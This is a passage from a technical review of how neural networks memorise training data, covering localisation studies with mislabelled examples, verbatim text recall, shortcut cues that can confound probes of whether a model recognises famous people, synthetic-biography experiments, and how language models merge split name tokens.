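Vitaly Feldman proposed a definition for single examples in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019). A network has memorised the label of an example if it gives that label after training on the example but probably would not have done so otherwise. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in deep learning*, write this as a score for example *i*, with input *x* and label *y*:

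$$\mathrm{mem}(i)=\Pr_{f\leftarrow D}\big[f(x_i)=y_i\big]-\Pr_{f'\leftarrow D\setminus i}\big[f'(x_i)=y_i\big]$$

The first term is the chance of a correct answer when the example was in the training set *D*, and the second is the chance when it was left out. "Correct" means matching the label in the data, even if that label is wrong. Suppose a researcher trains 100 networks on a full set of pictures and, for each of three pictures, another 100 without it:

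| Picture and label | Correct with it | Correct without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat, "cat" | 99 | 98 | 0.01 |
| Hairless cat, "cat" | 95 | 40 | 0.55 |
| Ordinary cat, "dog" | 97 | 2 | 0.95 |

A network learns to label an ordinary cat by training on other cats, but it has to memorise a wrong label. A hairless cat falls between these two cases, and memorising it is useful because it may help the network with other hairless cats. Feldman argued that a network needs to memorise such rare examples to do as well as possible on long-tailed data. It will then memorise errors too because, as *SoK* (2023) explains, a mislabelled example and a useful example of a rare group look statistically alike during training.

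The score can be badly misleading for famous entities. If the training set has 5,000 photographs of LeBron James, leaving one out changes almost nothing, so each photograph scores close to zero. The definition of memorised recognition avoids this by removing everything about the entity from the training set. Copies cause a similar problem. If a famous photograph appears 500 times, removing one copy leaves the rest, so the score stays near zero even if the network has stored the picture in detail.

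### Wrong labels in image networks

Training hundreds of networks takes a lot of compute, so researchers often put wrong labels in the training data instead. A network can match these labels only by memorising them.

In *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021) trained several image networks, chiefly VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, after shuffling the labels of a fraction of the pictures (half of them in the accuracy curves they show). Training ran for up to 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data. At each layer, they measured how easily flat boundaries could separate the classes.

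At the point in training when the network did best on new pictures, it had not yet learned the wrong labels and gave many of the mislabelled pictures their true class. By the end of training it had learned the wrong labels, and its late layers grouped the mislabelled pictures by those labels. Its early layers had hardly changed and still grouped these pictures by what they showed.

The researchers then reset the finished network's layers, one at a time, to their weights from an earlier epoch. Resetting the last convolutional layer gave more than 90% of the best accuracy they could have obtained by stopping training early. This is good evidence that the damage from the wrong labels depended on that layer. However, three more layers follow it, which kept their final weights. The result also doesn't show that the reset layer alone held the memorised labels, since a memory spread over several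 layers can fail when one of them changes.

Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, reached a different conclusion using three smaller sets of experiments on image networks. They mislabelled 10% of the pictures and trained for 50 epochs. In a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10, the mislabelled pictures contributed about as much to the size of the weight updates as the correctly labelled 90%, but their share was not notably larger in any one layer.

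Resetting the final layers of the trained network to their weights from earlier epochs had little effect on its memory of the wrong labels, even though it had matched fewer than 20% of those labels until epoch 30. The layers that mattered most varied between the three network designs, and they were largely the same layers that mattered for correctly labelled pictures.

Maini and colleagues then reset a single layer to its random starting weights and retrained only that layer, using only correctly labelled pictures. For most layers, including the last few, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled pictures their wrong labels. The other layers must therefore have held enough information to reproduce those labels. If the wrong labels do not return, that does not show that the other layers lacked this information, because retraining may just have found a different solution. In one layer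 of a network for handwritten digits, accuracy on the wrong labels rose above 70% during retraining but ended below 10%.

The researchers also switched off individual units until the network changed its answer. This took 5.1 units on average for a mislabelled picture and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one, and the units were scattered over several layers in both cases. The researchers conclude that a few units spread through the network are responsible for memorisation. Mislabelled pictures may need fewer units partly because the network's general processing favours the true class, which makes a wrong answer easier to change.

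In a final experiment, they reserved some units at every layer for particular training pictures and switched those units off for testing. On CIFAR-10, the network's accuracy in reproducing the wrong labels it was trained on fell from 99.3% to 3.1%, while its accuracy on new pictures rose from 79.3% to 82.7%. Most of the correctly labelled training pictures that it no longer classified correctly were ambiguous or unusual. Training can therefore be designed to confine memorisation to chosen units, but this result does not show where memorisation sits in an ordinarily trained network.

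### Wrong labels in language tasks

The depth of memorisation also varies between tasks. Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, trained four 12-layer language models further on 12 classification tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another or sorting news by topic. They changed 15% of the labels in each task and tried four ways of locating the memorisation:

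- swapping layers with those of a copy trained on the correct labels
- retraining layers on correctly labelled examples
- measuring which layers would have to change most for the model to forget the wrong labels
- training probes to distinguish mislabelled examples from the rest

The methods were first tested on models in which only two known layers could learn the mislabelled task. Swapping and retraining almost always found the right layers. The other two methods ranked a correct layer first only slightly more than 60% of the time, compared with about 17% for random guessing.

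In the main experiment, for most combinations of model and task, changing even the most effective single layer undid less than 15% as much memorisation as changing all 12. In the two tasks that Dankers and Titov describe in detail, fully reversing the memorisation required changing 7 to 10 layers. Early layers mattered more overall, especially for comparing sentences or judging grammar, but later layers mattered more for sorting texts by topic.

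The better the models handled new examples of a task, the later the wrong labels took over, with a rank correlation of 0.75 across all models. "Generalise first, memorise second" therefore describes some tasks fairly well but others poorly. In a larger, 24-layer model, the middle layers mattered more than the late ones.

### Why the answers differ

Stephenson and colleagues measured their reset networks' accuracy on new pictures, while Maini and colleagues checked whether the wrong labels survived. A network could regain most of its accuracy on new pictures and still remember many wrong labels. The amount of mislabelled data and the length of training also differed greatly, and Dankers and Titov started from models that had already learned a language. Network design alone is a less likely explanation, because Stephenson and colleagues report similar results for a design closely related to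 the one Maini and colleagues used.

Memorisation can also begin in earlier layers than those where it becomes visible. Dankers and Titov measured, at each layer, whether mislabelled examples were closer to the average of their true class or of their assigned one. The examples moved gradually toward the assigned class, starting in the first layers. Replacing the lower six layers stopped this movement in every task, but replacing the upper six did so in only a few. Looking for the layer where the wrong label becomes readable may therefore point to late layers even when memorisation started early.

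Scores that add up over layers have a similar weakness, because each layer inherits what earlier layers computed. *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders* (2024) reports that the last layer of an eight-layer vision encoder had the highest memorisation score, but the largest increase from one layer to the next came at layer 6. The increase is more informative about where memorisation happens.

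Memorising wrong labels is an imperfect model of recognising famous people, because a wrong label contradicts what the picture shows, unlike the name "LeBron James" on his photograph. Maini and colleagues' tests on unusual but correctly labelled pictures are a closer match. When they retrained any one layer using only typical pictures, the network still classified the unusual ones correctly, so here too no single layer was essential.

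### Text that a model knows word for word

Studies of word-for-word memorisation have more often pointed to early layers. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) examined Pythia, a family of language models with public training data. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. For saved versions of each model, they calculated how training on a passage would change the model's error on that passage, and which weights would be responsible for the change.

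The effect was spread through the model but strongest in the lower layers. Passages that occurred more than five times in the training data were also subject to more interference from other text, particularly in those layers, which may explain why the model needed to see them repeatedly. Much of the memorisation happened before or while the model learned basic grammar, so generalisation did not clearly come first during training.

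To test whether they had found the right weights, Eichin and colleagues set the most influential ones to zero. After they removed at most two in every 10,000 weights from the billion-parameter version of Pythia, it could reproduce almost none of the 64 memorised passages. Smaller removals barely affected its predictions for other text. In models up to that size, disabling a single attention head could also prevent recall. The input vectors changed a great deal when the model trained on the passages, but removing their weights damaged its performance on all text, so a large change during training is weak evidence of where a memory is stored.

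Some apparently memorised text may need little memory, since a model can continue a numbered list or a standard legal notice without having seen that exact one. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, call a passage guessed if its continuation is largely predictable from its opening, and recalled otherwise. They trained image-style classifiers on the attention patterns of three larger Pythia models. Guessed passages produced distinctive patterns in lower layers, while recalled passages relied on attention between neighbouring tokens in upper layers.

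This may explain part of the disagreement between earlier studies, since those that mixed the two would find different layers depending on the proportions. It does not fully explain Eichin and colleagues' result, because they had excluded repetitive passages and code. However, Dentan and colleagues' category of guessed text is broader, so some guessed text may have remained. Dentan and colleagues also looked only at attention, so they could have missed storage in the MLPs.

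By the definition used here, a guessed passage is mostly a product of general processing, because a model that never saw it could produce much of it. If Dentan and colleagues are right, the general processing behind guessed text is most visible in lower layers, and stored text is most visible in upper layers. That would fit the traditional view of depth, but idioms show the opposite pattern.

### Idioms and facts in older models

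*Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms* (2022) tracks the final word of idioms through the layers of two sizes each of the older language models GPT-2 and BERT. At each layer, it measures the word's probability and its rank among all possible words. For memorised idioms, the right word reached the top of the ranking in early layers while its probability was still close to zero, and later layers raised the probability. The paper concludes that the model retrieves the idiom in early layers and its confidence increases in later ones.

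A researcher who looked only at probability would therefore place the same memory much later in the network. The paper also suggests that early layers often detect local patterns, such as common word pairs, and use them to promote predictions that are not memorised. If so, early layers would contribute both general and stored information.

Dankers and Titov's review of earlier work reports the same early retrieval for facts in GPT-2 and BERT. It also cites studies that place facts in middle layers and, for BERT, in the top ones. A model takes several steps to get from a name to a stored fact, and different methods may detect different steps, which could explain some of the disagreement.

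Merullo and colleagues looked for memorisation according to how many inputs rely on each part of a model's weights, rather than by layer. They split the MLP weight matrices of OLMo 2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, into components and estimated how much the model's error on ordinary text would rise if each one changed. Components that many inputs rely on score higher than those that only a few use. At one layer, the lower-scoring half of the components responded 23% more strongly to memorised passages than to other text.

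Removing low-scoring components suppressed word-for-word recitation. It also made the model worse at answering factual questions from memory, but not at finding answers in a supplied text. This suggests that recalling facts depends on more specialised weights than reading does. But arithmetic also got worse, so a component that few inputs use does not necessarily store a fact about an entity.

Attempts to remove memorised images from a network have not settled where it stores them. *Finding DoRI* (2025) compared two methods for finding the weights behind memorised pictures in an image generator. One method found such weights in only four of the seven layers it examined, while the other found them in all seven. The researchers eventually removed the pictures by adjusting all of the generator's weights.

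### Subtracting what the scene gives away

A network may identify something in a picture because it stored that picture, or because the surroundings make the answer likely. Meehan, Bordes and colleagues (2023) separated the two in *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?* by comparing a network trained on the picture with one that was not. They call identification that relies on the stored picture *déjà vu* memorisation.

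The researchers divided ImageNet into three sets with no pictures in common. They trained one network on set A and an identical one on set B, both without labels. They then took a picture from A and cut out a piece of the background that did not include the main object. Each network converted this piece into a vector, and the researchers found the pictures in the third set whose vectors were closest. If most of those pictures showed a dam, say, they counted "dam" as the network's answer.

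Both networks matched a piece showing part of a concrete wall to dams, because concrete walls and dams often appear together. The second network matched a piece showing only water to turtles and submarines, but the first still matched it to dams because it had stored the connection between that particular patch of water and the dam beside it.

For a group of pictures from A, the déjà vu score is

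$$\text{déjà vu}=\text{accuracy}_A-\text{accuracy}_B$$

where each network is scored on the pictures it is most confident about, usually the top 20%. With one training method, the score rose from under 10 percentage points after 250 epochs to over 30 after 1,000. The usual check for overfitting, which compares a probe's accuracy on training pictures and new ones, did not reveal this increase.

Meehan and colleagues also counted individual pictures after 1,000 epochs of training. For more than 15% of the pictures in A, only the network trained on A found the right object. For fewer than 5%, only the other network did, which must have been by chance. Subtracting the second share from the first leaves at least 10% of the pictures as memorised.

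The score fell sharply when the researchers discarded the network's last few layers, which people normally remove after training. But they could still reconstruct some training pictures from the remaining layers, so discarding the last ones did not remove all the memorised content.

Other researchers have adapted the test to CLIP, a vision-language model that matches pictures with captions. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) explains that they use a training caption to find similar public pictures and check whether these contain the objects in the original photograph, including those the caption does not mention. They then repeat this with a model that was not trained on that picture and caption. *Captured by Captions* (2025) points out that counting objects misses other things a model can memorise, such as where the objects are. The problem is worse for famous people, because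 "person" and "ball" would describe almost any basketball player, so a test for LeBron James would have to check who is in the pictures.

It would also need two comparison networks, one trained without the test photographs and one trained without LeBron James at all. Suppose they name him correctly this often:

| Training data | The test photographs | New photographs of him |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 98% | 90% |
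| Everything except the test photographs and their copies | 90% | 90% |
| Everything except LeBron James | 1% | 1% |

Removing the test photographs from the training data lowers recognition by 8 percentage points, which is the contribution of storing those exact pictures. Removing the rest of his data lowers it by another 89 points, which is the contribution of learning about him more generally. Both contributions depend on memorisation, but only the larger one helps the network recognise him in a new picture.

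### When a known picture passes for a known person

Most comparisons of famous and rare entities have no such control. Researchers tend to take celebrity pictures from the web, which is also the source of the network's training data, and popular photographs exist in many copies. Pictures of obscure people are less likely to have been in the training data and, if they were, probably appeared only once or twice.

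Suppose the network above names rare people correctly in 30% of photographs it has never seen. Its accuracy is 68 points higher for the test photographs of LeBron James and 60 points higher for new photographs of him, so most of the gap comes from familiarity with him rather than with particular photographs. Another network with the same accuracy on rare people might score 98% on the test photographs of him but only 35% on new ones, so its gap would fall from 68 points to 5.

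If the famous pictures were in the network's training data and the rare ones were not, a familiarity probe may learn to detect pictures the network has seen before. Testing the probe on other celebrities would not expose this mistake if their pictures were also in the training data. Photographs taken after the training data was collected avoid this problem, and altered versions of famous pictures can provide a further check.

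In text, the wording around a name can be as familiar to a model as the name itself. "Four-time NBA champion LeBron James" may appear verbatim many times in the training data, while a similar phrase about an obscure player may never appear. If the model retrieves set phrases in early layers, as it seems to do with idioms, a probe could find an early difference that comes from the phrase rather than the name. For models with public training data, researchers can search the data for each test sentence and discard any that appear. Otherwise, they can put famous and rare names into the same newly written sentences. When they read the activations at the last token of the name, they need to vary the words before the name.

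## Surface cues that go with fame, and how to control for them

Newly written sentences and unseen photographs stop a network from relying on familiar phrases and pictures, but famous and obscure entities still differ in other ways. For example, famous people's names often split into fewer tokens, and more of their photographs are professional. A classifier could separate the two groups by these differences alone, and the result would look like recognition.

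*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a *shortcut* as a rule that works on test data resembling the training data but fails when conditions change. In its simplest example, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but performed at chance when position no longer indicated the shape, because it had learned the positions and not the shapes. The first test could not have revealed this, since rules based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (the stars were larger) would all have passed it.

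### Shortcuts in the network and in the probe

Either the network or the researcher's probe can rely on a shortcut. Suppose a vision-language model names the footballer Lionel Messi in every test photograph, but he always wears an Argentina shirt with the number 10. The model may be using the shirt instead of his face, much as the models in *CounterCount* gave the usual answer when the picture showed something else. The researcher can check by showing the model Messi in a plain shirt and a stranger in the Argentina shirt.

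Suppose the model does recognise Messi by his face, and the researcher trains a probe to separate 200 famous footballers from 200 obscure ones. If the famous players' pictures come from news agencies and the others from small clubs' websites, the probe may learn to detect sharpness or image compression. The model represents these properties but does not need them to identify anyone. Geirhos and colleagues describe a similar problem with a network trained to detect pneumonia, which learned to identify the hospital an X-ray came from. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others, so the network predicted it fairly well until researchers tested it on scans from new hospitals.

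Balancing the photographs would correct the probe but would not stop the model from relying on the shirt. If the model were retrained without Messi, it could no longer connect the shirt with his name, so by the definition used here the original model's recognition was memorised, even if that model never learned his face. The retrained model would still represent sharpness and compression, so a new probe could still classify Messi as famous from these cues, although the model had never encountered him.

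Geirhos and colleagues advise against crediting a network with a high-level ability when a shortcut could explain the result, and recommend testing whether a simple method does surprisingly well. For names, one can train a classifier on token counts, letter patterns and the frequency of each name part, without using the network. If this classifier reaches an AUROC of 0.85, a probe on the network that reaches 0.90 is much less impressive.

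### Cues in names and pictures

| Cue | How it can look like familiarity | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer tokens per name | A short name's last token has fewer earlier tokens to combine, whoever the person is | Match the groups on token count |
| Common name parts | The network knows "Michael" and "Jordan" from other people | Build the comparison names from equally common parts |
| Plausible spelling | Invented names may contain odd letter sequences that the network can detect immediately | Use real name parts and match the groups on how typical their spelling is |
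| Question wording | Questions about stars may mention titles or awards | Ask the same questions about both groups |
| Professional photography | Famous people's pictures are sharper and better lit | Take both groups from the same photographers and events, at the same resolution |
| Typical settings | A stage or a podium suggests a famous person | Swap the backgrounds between groups or use a plain one |
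| Uniforms | A well-known team's shirt suggests a well-known player | Compare teammates, or show only the face |
| Visible text | The model may read a name on a shirt or in a caption | Mask text in both groups |

Suppose 70 of 100 famous names have two tokens and 30 have three, while 30 of 100 obscure names have two and 70 have three. Token count alone then separates the groups with an AUROC of 0.70. Keeping 30 names of each length in each group lowers the AUROC to 0.5 but discards 80 of the 200 names. Brzezinka measured the effects of both token count and wording in the Bielik models.

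Matching can also remove part of the effect the researcher wants to measure. Tokenisers usually give common strings their own tokens, so a surname may be a single token because its bearer is famous. If the researcher keeps only famous people whose names span several tokens, those people may be less familiar to the model than the average famous person.

A control can introduce a new cue if it applies to only one group. For example, if text appears mostly in pictures of famous people and the researcher masks only the text, the mask itself will indicate fame. Masking similar areas in the other pictures prevents this. Removing one cue may also leave another that carries the same information. Geirhos and colleagues mention a hiring tool that favoured men even without applicants' names, because it could infer gender from details such as the name of a women's college. The simple classifier is therefore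 worth running again after all the controls are in place.

A probe that reads a late layer can still pick up photographic cues. In *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks in the Face of Caricature*, Hill, Parde and colleagues (2018) studied a 101-layer network trained to identify 58,020 people from 5.7 million photographs. They tested it on 1,400 computer-generated pictures of 140 scanned heads, each seen from five angles under two kinds of lighting. The top layer separated the individuals almost perfectly, but a linear classifier could also use it to identify the lighting with 95% accuracy and estimate the viewing angle to within about 6 degrees on average. A probe for fame could learn to use lighting in the same way, even on the top layer of a very good face-recognition network.

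### Page views and a model's own probabilities

Researchers often use page views to decide which entities count as famous. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, checked this measure against 22 open language models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. For each entity *e*, they calculated the average log-probability that a model gives to the tokens of the name:

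$$\mathrm{Fam}(e)=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\log P(t_\ell\mid t_1,\dots,t_{\ell-1})$$

Here *L* is the number of tokens and *t* stands for the individual tokens. The rank correlation between this value and the entity's Wikipedia page views from 2015 to 2024 averaged 0.70 over the 22 models and ranged from 0.51 to 0.85. In the Qwen2.5 family, it rose from 0.51 in the smallest model to 0.85 in the largest.

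A correlation of 0.70 means that one ranking accounts for about half the variation in the other. Page views should therefore work reasonably well for comparing large groups that differ greatly in fame, but not for deciding which of two similarly popular people is more familiar to a model. Abdallah and colleagues also note that someone prominent in specialist or non-English text may have few page views but still be familiar to a model.

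The log-probability of a name is also an imperfect measure of familiarity. "John Smith" scores well because both parts are common, even if the model has learned nothing about any particular John Smith. Some of the agreement with page views may therefore come from the same surface cues that a familiarity study has to remove. Matching famous and obscure names on log-probability would not solve this, because it would also remove some of the familiarity being studied. A model gives "James" a high probability after "LeBron" largely because LeBron James appears in its training data. A separate letter-based model trained only on obscure people's names is a safer control for spelling.

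In their main experiment, Abdallah and colleagues tested whether language models use fame itself as a shortcut when they choose an answer. They took 12,210 questions and kept the right answer fixed while changing the three wrong ones. On a set of 874 questions that need several steps of reasoning, the correlation between being correct and choosing a popular option averaged −0.86 when every wrong option was more popular than the right answer, and +0.20 when every wrong option was less popular.

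These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because the design largely determines whether they are positive or negative. If every wrong option is more popular than the right one, even a model that guesses at random will choose an option more popular than the right one whenever it is wrong.

The wrong options the models chose are more informative. When all three wrong options were more popular than the right answer, DeepSeek-V2-Lite answered 31.1% of these questions correctly and chose one of the two most popular options 66.0% of the time. Those choices made up about 96% of its errors, compared with 67% if its errors had been spread evenly over the three wrong options. Fame therefore seems to have influenced which mistakes the model made, but it did not lower overall accuracy, which was 31.2% when the wrong options were chosen at random. The researchers suggest that some very famous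 wrong answers are also easier to rule out.

### Why the largest difference may not matter most

Suppose a difference between famous and obscure names remains after all the controls and accounts for 40% of the variation in a layer. The network may still make little use of it. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to report several properties of an input through separate outputs. They then measured how much of a layer's variation each property explained:

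$$R_f^2=1-\frac{\sum_i\lVert\mathbf x_i-\hat{\mathbf x}_i(f)\rVert^2}{\sum_i\lVert\mathbf x_i\rVert^2}$$

In this formula, **x** is the layer's activation vector for input *i* minus the average vector, and **x̂** is the best linear prediction of **x** from property *f* alone.

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a network learned to report two properties of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy property was the value of one number, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The network learned to report both perfectly, including on new inputs, but the easy property explained over 50% of the variation in the last layer before the output, and the hard one only about 5%.

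The gap arises partly because the network learns the easy property first. Training it on the hard property first narrowed the gap but did not close it. A network can also compute the hard property in more ways than the easy one, and it can spread the intermediate steps over several directions that the measure above does not count. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard property first and counted these directions, the gap disappeared.

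Frequency had a similar effect. Properties present in 10% of the training examples explained less of the variation than equally difficult properties present in 50%, although the network output all of them correctly. A layer could therefore represent something weakly because it was rare in training, even if the network uses it just as reliably.

A small share of the variation can also have a large effect on behaviour. Shifting the activations along the direction for the hard property changed the network's answer about that property but not its answer about the easy one. The shift needed was smaller than the one needed to change the answer about the easy property. However, networks do not always represent easy properties more strongly. In one test, an image network with residual connections represented shape more strongly than colour, although it took longer to learn shape.

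The same caution applies to networks trained on photographs of faces. In *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*, Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020) found that a person's identity explained on average 69.1% of the variation in a top-layer unit, compared with 0.45% for gender and 0.2% for viewing angle. Yet by combining all 512 units, they could classify gender with 91.1% accuracy and estimate viewing angle to within 7.35 degrees.

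Even if fame similarly dominates a layer, the layer may still distinguish famous people from one another, as in the earlier CKA example. The share of variation is worth reporting, but only alongside a probe and an intervention. The imbalance can also distort similarity scores. Lampinen and colleagues found that networks trained only on hard tasks could look less similar to each other than to networks trained on easy ones, even though the hard-task networks had all learned the same tasks.

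### Invented people in controlled training data

Matching removes only the cues a researcher has thought of. A stronger method is to invent the entities, randomly assign how often each one appears in the training data, and train a network from scratch. Fame then has no systematic connection with how a name is spelled or anything else about the entity.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people, each with a unique name and six facts, such as a birth date, a university and an employer. They trained 12-layer language models on short biographies of these people, generated from sentence templates. They trained the models further on questions about half of the people and tested them on questions about the other half.

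A model trained on one biography per person learned to continue the biographies almost perfectly but could answer only 9.7% of the questions, even though it had gone through the whole dataset 540 times. Training on five biographies per person, with different wording and sentence order, raised this to 96.6%. Varying only the wording gave 41%. How often someone appears in the training data can therefore be a poor measure of exposure if the text is always the same.

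Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple probes on the model's last layer at several points in each biography to find where each fact could be decoded. When the model had been trained on one biography per person, a probe for the employer was only about 2% accurate until just before the employer's name. The model had apparently learned to predict each fact from the preceding ones instead of connecting it to the person. When it had been trained on five varied biographies per person, the probes were almost perfectly accurate from the person's name alone, before the text had mentioned any fact.

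Varied exposure had therefore moved the facts to an earlier token position. The probes cannot show whether it also moved them to an earlier layer, because they all read the last one. They also tested for facts, so they do not show where a familiarity signal would appear.

*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) used similar biographies to follow how a model learns. The researchers built each full name at random from lists of 900 first and middle names and 1,000 surnames. They trained some models on everyone equally often and others on a few people much more often than the rest. The main model had 8 layers and 44 million parameters, and they tested it on wordings that the training data had not used for the person in question.

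The model learned in three phases. It first learned which answers are common in general, such as which cities people are often born in. Its performance then plateaued before it began to learn facts about individuals. The plateau was longer when there were more people to learn about and shorter when some people appeared much more often than others.

During the level phase, the model was learning where to direct its attention. Zucchet and colleagues showed this by saving the attention patterns of a partly trained model and using them in a second model trained from scratch. When the patterns came from after the level phase, the second model began learning individual facts without going through a level phase itself. First-layer attention that combines the parts of a name appeared even sooner, within a few hundred training steps.

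Much of this attention seems general. Training on a subset of people first and then on everyone increased the total number of facts the model learned, so what it learned from the first group probably helped with the others. Allen-Zhu and Li likewise report that including varied biographies of some "celebrities" made it easier to extract facts about people who had only one biography.

Memories of particular people seem to depend more on the MLPs than on attention. When Zucchet and colleagues took a trained model and trained it further on new people, it quickly forgot many facts about the earlier ones, but its attention patterns hardly changed. A very small network with an MLP and no attention forgot in much the same way. This evidence is indirect and does not show which MLP layers hold the memories.

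The models also gave confident but wrong answers about people they had never seen, and began doing so when they started to learn facts about individuals. They were less confident about these people than about people in the training data. Unusual spelling is unlikely to explain this familiarity effect, because every full name was a random combination of common names.

### Swapping who is famous

Even when names are assigned at random, training can reintroduce surface cues to fame. Suppose there are 64,000 people and the *i*-th person appears with a frequency proportional to 1/*i*. The most famous person then appears in about 8.6% of all biographies, whereas an average first name from a list of 900 appears in about 0.1%. That person's first name is therefore unusually common, and a probe could detect this even if the network does not recognise the full name.

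Reusing name parts controls for how familiar each part is. If "Mara Quill" and "Tomas Brandt" appear 1,000 times each, the researcher can add "Mara Brandt" and "Tomas Quill" with 10 appearances each. All four parts then appear equally often, so a signal that only added up the familiarity of the parts could not separate the famous names from the rare ones.

It is even better to train a second network in which the famous and rare people swap roles. Suppose a familiarity score gives these results:

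| Name | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mara Quill | 0.9 (famous) | 0.5 (rare) |
| Mara Brandt | 0.3 (rare) | 0.7 (famous) |

In the first network alone, the famous name scores 0.6 higher. But each name gains only 0.4 when it becomes famous, so the remaining 0.2 must come from the names themselves. Repeating the comparison at every layer would show where exposure changes the network. Several pairs of networks are necessary, because two training runs can also differ by chance.

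Blauch, Behrmann and Plaut made a similar comparison for faces by testing a network before and after familiarisation. The test pictures had the same lighting, backgrounds and clothes both times, so these alone could not explain the gain at the output layer. However, photographs of the same person can share a hairstyle or a setting, and the network could have learned to link these to the person from the training pictures and used that link on the new ones.

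### From small models to deployed ones

Small models trained on invented people resemble large ones in some respects. Zucchet and colleagues chose their set-up partly because earlier work had found that both kinds of model follow the same steps to get from a name to a fact. The three phases of learning also appeared in models with up to 400 million parameters, and in a design that replaces attention with another way of combining tokens. Allen-Zhu and Li report that their results held in follow-up work with a billion parameters and 20 million people.

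The training data is much less realistic. Most facts in these biographies are independent of one another, whereas a real person's nationality, profession and birthplace often help predict each other. The biographies also contain only biographical facts, while a deployed model's training data mentions the same person in news reports, jokes and arguments. Zucchet and colleagues found more forgetting than an earlier study of a large language model did, probably because their training data changed more abruptly.

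Findings about depth are especially hard to carry over from a small model to a large one. In an 8-layer model, the first layer can combine the parts of a name and the last attention layer can fetch the answer, which leaves only six layers in between. A 60-layer model can spread the same steps over many layers or repeat some of them, so researchers have to examine that model's own activations to find where each step happens.

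## How a language model turns a name into an entity and its facts

In the prompt "Pietro Mennea was a citizen of", GPT-2's tokenizer splits the Italian sprinter's name into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". The model first looks up a vector for each token, so the vector at "nea" starts with no information about the other three. In the early layers, attention heads bring information about those tokens to the position of "nea", where MLPs combine it with what is already there. Researchers call this merging of several tokens into one representation *detokenisation*.

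MLPs in the following layers add attributes, such as Italy and athletics, to the same position (*attribute enrichment*). Meanwhile, the prompt's last token, "of", receives information from "citizen" that the answer should be a country. Attention heads in later layers then bring the matching attribute from "nea" to "of" (*attribute extraction*), and the model predicts "Italy".

Researchers pieced this sequence together from experiments on different models, most of which tested only one or two of the steps.

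### Merging the pieces of a word

Testing whether a model has merged a word correctly requires a correct result to compare against. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) took words that the tokenizer normally keeps as one token, such as "poor", and made the model read them in two pieces, such as "po" and "or". They then measured the cosine similarity, near the end of the network, between the vector at the last piece and the vector for the whole word. They call this similarity *canonicity*.

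Canonicity predicts behaviour fairly well. In Llama2-7B, the 20% of split words with the highest canonicity led to the same next-token prediction as the whole word 78% of the time, compared with 24% for the lowest 20%. When merging fails, the model may treat the last piece as the start of another word. After "advance" and "d", for example, it predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" began "draft" or "diet".

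To find which components do the merging, Busigin and Pinter paired words that share a piece. "Po" and "or" merge well in Llama2-7B (canonicity 0.91), but "err" and "or" merge badly (0.48). They copied activations at "or" from the successful run into the failed one and measured how far the result moved towards "poor". Since the second piece is the same in both runs, only attention can introduce the difference. Copying the attention output of layer 1 closed 53% of the gap. (They count layers from zero, so layer 1 is the second layer.)

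Other pairs, such as "folder" (0.94) and "food" (0.51), share the first piece, "fo". For these pairs, copying layer 1's attention output closed only 1% of the gap, but copying that layer's MLP output closed 53%. Merging therefore happens in two stages. Attention first brings in information about the earlier piece, and the MLP then combines it with the last piece.

Attention also mixes neighbouring words in ordinary text, so the researchers repeated the first test on pairs like "the cat" and "a cat". Copying the attention output closed 6.2% of the gap for these pairs and 50.8% for split words on the same measure.

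Busigin and Pinter found the two stages in all twelve models they tested, but the depth varied with how each model encodes token positions. Some models learn a separate vector for each position and add it to the token's vector. Others use *rotary* encoding, which makes attention depend directly on the distance between two tokens. Busigin and Pinter summarise the range as 1 to 5 layers with rotary encoding and 5 to 10 with learned positions. Words split into more pieces take more layers, which matters for names. The table gives the first layer, counted from zero, at which copying the residual stream closed at least 80% of the gap.

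| Position encoding | Models | 2 pieces | 3 pieces | 4 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | 6 | 1–3 | 2–5 | 5–6 |
| ALiBi, which weakens attention with distance | 1 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| Learned positions | 5 | 5–10 | 8–14 | 11–17 |

Model size, number of layers, tokenizer and training data did not separate the groups. The researchers suspect that rotary encoding lets an attention head pick out the preceding token immediately, but did not test this.

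### Predicting whether the pieces will merge

Busigin and Pinter also built a probe that predicts from an early layer whether a split word will merge successfully. They took the fifth of split words with the highest canonicity and the fifth with the lowest, and averaged the activations of each group at the layer where 80% of the gap had closed (layer 2 in Llama2-7B). The probe scores a new word by how far its activation **x** lies along the line between the two averages:

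$$\text{score}=\frac{\boldsymbol\mu_{\text{success}}-\boldsymbol\mu_{\text{failure}}}{\lVert\boldsymbol\mu_{\text{success}}-\boldsymbol\mu_{\text{failure}}\rVert}\cdot\mathbf x$$

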